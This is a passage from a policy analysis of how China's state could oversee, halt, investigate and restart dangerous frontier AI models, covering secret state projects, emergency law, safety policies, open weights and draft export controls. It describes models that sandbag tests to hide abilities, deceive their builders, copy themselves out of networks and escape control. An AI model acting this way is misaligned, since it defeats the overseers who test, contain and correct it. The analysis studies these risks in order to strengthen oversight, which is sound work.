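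There is also no public evidence of a secret Chinese frontier AI project. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the government would try to hide one. But such a project would need a great many advanced chips, a lot of electricity and some of the country's best researchers, so outsiders might notice the construction or the fact that well-known scientists had stopped publishing.

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, describes such a project in detail. China's leader decides in mid-2026 to nationalise AI research because the country is falling behind. The best researchers gradually join a collective led by an invented company, DeepCent. The government builds the collective a guarded development zone beside a nuclear power station and sends most new chips there. Chinese spies later steal a leading American model. In both of the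 scenario's endings, the Chinese project's most advanced AI pursues its own aims and deceives the government that built it.

Events have already diverged from the story, since China's leading developers were still separate companies in late 2026. The story also does not treat secrecy or racing as specifically Chinese failings, since the American AI escapes control too in one ending. It is useful because it shows how a state takeover could bring gains and losses together. The fictional project has more computing power and tighter security than the companies had separately, but the state created it to win a race, so its leaders have little patience for doubts about the model.

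### A dangerous model in a secret state project

In the last of the four test cases, a government institute trains a model in a closed facility with researchers from several companies. Suppose the institute's engineers notice that the model deliberately underperforms on some tests, perhaps to hide what it can do.

The model would be physically easy to stop. The institute's director controls the computers and could shut them down within minutes, without waiting for a regulator to find a legal basis. However, the filing regime would not apply, and the CAC might not know the model exists. Engineers who wanted to stop it would have to convince a director who had promised results, and the director would then have to convince the leaders who had approved the project.

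When the party-state seizes or redirects a laboratory, it becomes the developer, so its control cannot substitute for the developer's safety work. Somebody inside the project still has to test the model, read its logs and decide whether its behaviour is dangerous. If the government did not recruit people for that work, or dispersed the company teams that used to do it, no other part of the state would be ready to take over.

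Problems in secret programmes can stay hidden for years. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and this remained the official explanation until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had been responsible. The Soviet state had the power to close the laboratory, but used it to protect a biological weapons programme it had promised not to have.

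A more recent comparison is the Rocket Force, which operates most of China's nuclear missiles. Xi replaced its commanders in 2023 amid reports of corruption. Bloomberg later reported that, according to American intelligence, some missiles contained water instead of fuel and some silo lids did not work properly. Outsiders cannot confirm these details, and some analysts doubt them. If they are partly right, officials in one of the country's most important military programmes hid serious defects from the leadership. The purge also shows that the leadership can act severely against a secret programme once it learns of a problem.

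Secret projects can still do careful work. Physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere and calculated that it could not. They had the skill to ask the question and leaders who wanted the answer. A Chinese AI project might have both, particularly if senior scientists such as Andrew Yao were involved.

Foreign governments might provide a check of last resort. If American intelligence learned that the model was deceiving its testers, Washington could send a warning through the new channel for AI incidents. Washington would risk revealing how it knew, and Beijing might suspect a trap. Chinese officials would find the warning easier to believe if they could compare it with the opinion of someone inside the project who had no stake in its success.

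The party could arrange for that without giving anyone the power to overrule it. A few scientists with full access to the model could report directly to the Standing Committee, bypassing the project's director. The research centres of the 1980s similarly gave leaders advice that did not come from a single ministry. The scientists would be weaker than the board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, since the leaders who appointed them could ignore or dismiss them. But the leadership would at least hear about the engineers' suspicions from someone who had not promised it a successful model.

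## What a stop order leaves to be done

The sixth premise of the argument for substitution is that the harm ends once Chinese leaders hear such a warning, believe it and order the laboratory to stop. This is sometimes true. In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini model's ability to generate pictures of people after discovering a fault, which Zhang and colleagues cite as a comparatively minor incident that a company handled by restricting access. But an agent that has copied itself to other computers, or a set of weights that strangers have downloaded, can keep causing harm after the developer has switched everything off.

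Even when a stop order ends the immediate danger, somebody has to find every running copy of the model, preserve the evidence and work out what went wrong. They also have to check whether earlier versions have the same fault, repair or retire the model, and judge when it is safe to restart. The state could do some of this with its ordinary powers. The rest requires people who know the model and records the company made before the crisis.

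### The work after a halt

A developer usually has more than one copy of a model. Some serve the public, others run on engineers' machines or sit in backups, and training leaves behind a series of saved versions called checkpoints. People's Daily reported in July 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each parameter takes up four bits, the model needs about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive.

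Officials can lock a building, cut its power and order cloud companies to search their computers, but they need someone to tell them which files are the model and where the company keeps them. The search also has to find every copy. If there were 20 copies and searchers had a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, they would find all 20 only about 36% of the time. A copy the model had made for itself would not be on the company's list of copies. Finding it would depend on network logs and on engineers who could tell the model's traffic from everything else.

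Officials are in a better position to preserve the evidence. Police who investigate cybercrime know how to seize disks, and an order not to delete anything could reach a company within the hour. Officials would have to stop the model carefully, since a power cut erases the computers' working memory. They can preserve only what the company recorded. If OpenAI had not logged what its agents wrote to each other during the attack on Hugging Face, investigators could have seized every disk and still not learned why the agents had acted together.

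Diagnosis is harder, because the same misbehaviour can have different causes. Kimi K3's escape, for example, may have been the fault of the model or of its testers. Engineers would normally repeat the incident in isolation and change one thing at a time, such as the environment, the instructions or the version of the model. Experts from CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory could do this, but they would need the company's engineers to show them how to run its software. Without the training records, they might establish what the model does but not how it came to do it.

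Fear of punishment could also keep people from telling investigators the truth. Zhang and colleagues recommend "blameless" investigations, which look for failures without trying to punish the people involved, because this encourages those closest to an incident to be honest. They point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI likewise does not treat reporting a serious incident as an admission of wrongdoing. The Chinese authorities dismissed or prosecuted people after SARS and the gene-edited babies. An engineer who fears arrest may not admit that she switched off a filter to save time. Beijing could promise leniency to anyone who cooperated, but this would help only if engineers believed the promise.

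The fault may also exist in models that are already on sale, since developers usually reuse much of their data and many of their methods. The state has an advantage here because public services have to register, including apps built on somebody else's model. The authorities should therefore be able to list many of the products a fault might affect. If an earlier model has open weights, official testers can examine it without asking anybody, though they would still need to know what to look for. A company's old test results could show when the behaviour first appeared, but only if the company had tested for it. Without those results, officials might have to choose between halting models that millions of people use and leaving a possible danger in place.

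Officials can retire a model without much help by banning its use and ordering the company to delete the weights. Repairing a model takes engineers, as it did with Fable 5. A Chinese developer without engineers who could do the repair might accept the loss of an unreleased model. But if factories and hospitals depended on a model already in use, officials would come under growing pressure to restart it unrepaired.

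The state can reserve the decision to restart for itself, but it could easily get this decision wrong. Suppose a repaired model still misbehaves in one task in 1,000. Officials who tested it on 300 tasks would have a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If they approved it and users gave it 100,000 tasks a day, it would misbehave about 100 times a day. Officials would need about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, and more if the model could distinguish some of the tests from real use.

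A ministry could pay for 3,000 tests. Designing tests that resemble the work the model failed at would be harder. The company's staff know that work best, but they may want the model back in service, so officials would have good reason to get a second opinion from a state institute.

### China's emergency system

China could base part of its response on its existing emergency system. According to Zhang and colleagues, it has had a single framework for emergencies since the early 2000s, which defines responsibilities and helps governments mobilise resources quickly. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs of trouble, response and rescue, and recovery and rebuilding. Officials have followed this sequence in natural disasters, severe accidents and outbreaks of disease.

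A stop order and the search for copies belong to the third phase, while diagnosis and the decision to restart come mostly in the fourth. People can do this work well only if somebody kept records and wrote procedures during the first two phases.

The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang and colleagues infer that the authorities are seriously considering AI disasters on the scale of major natural disasters. The plan gives officials a basis for treating an AI incident as an emergency, but mass monitoring suits some of the other dangers on the list much better. Ordinary people can report a tremor or notice that their neighbours are ill, but usually only a company's employees can monitor a model for misbehaviour inside its laboratory.

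In September 2025, TC260 issued a more detailed guide to emergencies involving generative AI services. It sorts incidents into ten types, which TC260 took from a 2023 national standard, and four levels of severity. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) gives content breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks as examples of the types. Zhang and colleagues add tampering with models and hidden backdoors. In the guide, TC260 also recommends automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, and asks providers to prepare for incidents, act quickly and review their own response afterwards.

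MLex reports that an incident's severity depends on the importance of the services and data affected, the business losses and the harm to society. These criteria work reasonably well after a public failure. But suppose an unreleased model tries to copy itself out of a developer's network and a filter stops it. This would have interrupted no service, cost the company almost nothing and harmed nobody. It may be the most important warning the company ever receives, yet the company could reasonably give it the lowest rating.

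China already requires fast reports of the incidents its rules cover. It allows four hours for reporting serious cybersecurity incidents. From January 2027, New York's frontier AI law will allow 72 hours, while California's law allows 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A shorter deadline would help little with the unreleased model, because its developer might not think there was anything to report.

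Officials got some practice with the emergency system in 2026, when they responded to risks from the AI agent OpenClaw. CNCERT warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. The AI Industry Alliance told organisations to monitor it in real time, and to shut down and trace any problem as soon as they found one. The official response therefore relied on users' own technical staff, even though anyone could inspect the agent's code.

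### Making safety policies compulsory

Zhang and colleagues argue that frontier safety policies could fill much of the gap in the first two phases. They compare their aim to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, and leave the fire escapes mostly to others. Providers already submit documents and pass tests before they can register a service. Under the proposal, a frontier developer would also have to do two things:

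- Maintain a policy that names several levels of dangerous capability beyond its current model's, and the safeguards it would add at each.
- Pass evaluations for catastrophic risk. Regulators might, for example, require it to run Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests and report the results.

Regulators could let companies choose their own thresholds, as California does, or prescribe safeguards for each threshold. Such rules have some precedent in China. In a February 2024 draft, TC260 told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have also drafted a model AI law that would require providers to assess and manage risks before and during deployment.

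The table summarises what Zhang and colleagues suggest for each phase and who would do most of the work.

| Phase | Suggested measures | Who would do most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Thresholds and planned safeguards; shared information about threats; direct lines to the authorities; standard tests | Companies, with officials and outside researchers helping on contacts and tests |
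| Monitoring and early warning | Dangerous-capability evaluations; monitoring of user queries; monitoring of computing clusters for self-copying AI | Companies and computing providers, with some testing by regulators and independent evaluators |
| Response and rescue | Repairs; suspension of public and internal access; reports to the authorities | Companies, with computing providers able to cut off hardware |
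| Recovery and reconstruction | Blameless investigations; revised safety policies; regular exercises | Companies, computing providers and government agencies |

This plan, one of the most detailed for using Chinese regulation against catastrophic AI risk, would use the state's power to make companies do safety work. Officials would check the policy and the test results, but company staff would write the policy, run many of the tests and monitor the model between tests. If Zhang and colleagues are right about what an emergency requires, state power complements company safety work in the first two phases.

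Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that safety policies work best for risks that people can foresee and measure, and that they depend on good tests, sensible thresholds and companies that keep their word. Companies that audit themselves may underreport problems, while government rules may be too rigid. Zhang and colleagues also cite Jonas Schuett, who has argued that the high cost of pausing gives developers a strong incentive to comply only superficially. A Chinese company could submit an impressive policy for registration without anyone in its laboratory reading it.

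Another weakness of registration is that developers file only after training a model. A policy with thresholds for future models would be a considerable improvement, because it would at least make developers think about their next model before training it. Regulators could go further by requiring developers to report test results during training.

RAND work published in 2025 starts closer to the emergency. In it, Elika Somani and colleagues developed protocols for detecting a loss of control, escalating the response and containing the system. Zhang and colleagues note that this work was written for Western institutions, but two of the measures they draw from it could suit China well. Computing providers, with help from the authorities, would monitor their clusters for signs that an AI was copying itself, and would cut off the hardware it needed to spread.

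Beijing could probably cut off hardware more easily than Washington could, because it has more influence over data centres and controls the electricity grid. Detecting a stolen or escaped model would be harder. On rented chips it may look much like any other customer's model, and the computing provider would need the developer's staff to describe what to look for. So even a plan that relies heavily on computing providers to contain the model needs some information from the developer.

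Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a company in trouble could call on outside experts the authorities had already vetted, and that companies and agencies should rehearse together. The disease drill of July 2019 did not make officials in Wuhan report bad news a few months later, but a rehearsal could still settle practical questions, such as which agency calls the company and who may restart a model.

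### Weights that anyone can download

In the third test case, a model with open weights turns out to be dangerous months after its release. The Chinese authorities could act against copies inside China, as Labenz suggests, but not against a copy on a computer abroad. If 10,000 people had downloaded the weights and governments somehow got 99% of them to delete their copies, 100 people would still have the weights, and any of them could make more copies.

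Publishing a model's weights changes most of the tasks that follow a halt. Finding every copy becomes practically impossible. A repaired version helps honest users, but anyone who wants the dangerous ability will keep the old one. Diagnosis becomes easier because any laboratory can examine the weights, and foreign researchers might find the cause before the developer does.

Once the weights are out, governments can mainly try to make the dangerous ability less useful. If the model finds flaws in software, the software's makers can fix them. If it helps people produce pathogens, laboratories that sell DNA can check their customers more carefully. These defences take time, and a developer that had tested the model before publishing it could have warned those who needed to prepare. A biological threat is probably the worst case, since people can download a model in hours but vaccines take months.

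Any check that prevents this kind of harm therefore has to happen before publication. The 2023 rules on generative AI give officials no clear authority to require such a check, but the export controls that China's commerce and science ministries proposed on 16 October 2026 would give them that authority for at least some models.

### The export-control draft

The commerce ministry said in published answers to reporters that it wanted to prevent technology from getting out of control or spreading improperly. It said people could use some of the AI systems on the list to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts six AI technologies that the ministries would ban from export and 17 that would need a licence.

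The core technology of the largest and most capable models, including their weights, source code and architecture, would need a licence. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a model is covered if it meets any one of three tests. ChinaTalk (2026) used estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI to work out which Chinese models meet the first two.

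| Test | Threshold | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations used in training | At least 10²⁶ | None released; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Number of parameters | At least 2 trillion | Four, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max |
| Ranking | World's top ten on certain measures at the time of export | Uncertain, because the ministries named no ranking |

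The most heavily trained Chinese models had used only about a fifth of the computation needed to meet the first test. The size test therefore matters more for now, but ChinaTalk notes that a developer could avoid it by making a model slightly smaller. The ranking test is much broader, covering overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency, so a model could need a licence for being among the ten safest in the world. Colville notes that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was then first in the usage ranking of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

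None of the three tests measures whether a model could cause severe harm. A small model trained on the wrong biological data might be more dangerous than a very large one and still not need a licence.

The proposed export bans are closer to the dangers that safety teams test for. They would cover AI that writes malicious code, changes it to avoid detection and could attack critical infrastructure, if it meets set technical thresholds. They would also cover high-performance agents for defence or core government systems. Systems that help people find software vulnerabilities would only need a licence, presumably because defenders use them too.

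Akin's list of AI technologies contains no threshold for helping someone make a biological weapon. The biomedical part of the draft would ban the export of techniques for giving pathogens new abilities, so the ministries consider that knowledge dangerous, but they have not applied the same concern to a model that might provide it.

The exemptions matter as much as the thresholds. Technology already in the public domain, for example through open-source release or an academic paper, falls outside the controls. Akin explains that this applies to every AI item on the list, including the banned ones. Foreigners could also keep using a restricted model through an API, an app or a website without the developer needing a licence. This exception is reasonable on safety grounds, since the developer can monitor such users and cut them off. Installing the model on infrastructure abroad would normally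 count as an export.

A company that wanted to publish the weights of a restricted model could get an automatic licence. The ministry said such exports could go ahead more or less as soon as the company reported them. Colville points out that no procedure yet exists for automatic technology licences, and that those for imported goods usually take ten working days. He thinks the government mainly wants to monitor open-source releases, but that it could later use the system to delay or block them. China's leaders have a strong reason to keep licences easy to get, because open models are central to their AI strategy.

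One part of the package took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list. The requirement also covers exports they had already begun. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with such an interim system. In their announcement, the two ministries ask for the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value. Officials learn who is sending what to whom, but not whether anybody has tested the technology for dangerous capabilities. Exporters also decide for themselves whether they need to register.

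On 23 October, within a week of the announcement, a social media account run by the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. The speed of these first known registrations suggests that the system imposes little delay, though a state outlet had an interest in reassuring the industry.

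The draft rules may even have encouraged some companies to publish models sooner. ChinaTalk notes that a model released before the rules become final will count as public and be exempt, so developers have a reason to hurry. If they shorten their safety testing to do so, rules partly meant to stop dangerous technology from spreading could briefly help it spread.

The comment period closed on 15 November, and by early December there was no public sign that the ministries had adopted the changes. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), dated 1 December, describes the final scope as undecided. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, also treats the changes as a proposal. Law firms sometimes write such articles weeks before they appear, so the dates alone are only weak evidence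 that the changes were still pending in December. The registration requirement stays in force until the revised catalogue takes effect.

If the ministries adopt the draft unchanged, the controls will apply only before a release. In the third test case, the company believes its model is harmless when it publishes the weights. It gets an automatic licence, or needs none because the model is too small. By the time somebody discovers the dangerous modification, the model is in the public domain and therefore exempt. A ban on exporting cyber-capable systems would stop the release only if somebody had already found the model's cyber capability, and a developer that does not look for it has nothing to declare.

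Officials could change this by requiring the results of dangerous-capability evaluations before issuing a licence. They would also have to apply the requirement to smaller models and let testers hold a release while investigating a worrying result. If automatic licences for technology took the same ten working days as those for goods, Shanghai AI Laboratory could probably run a prepared set of tests in that time. A human uplift study, which needs volunteers and sometimes months of laboratory work, would have to start while the company was still developing the model.
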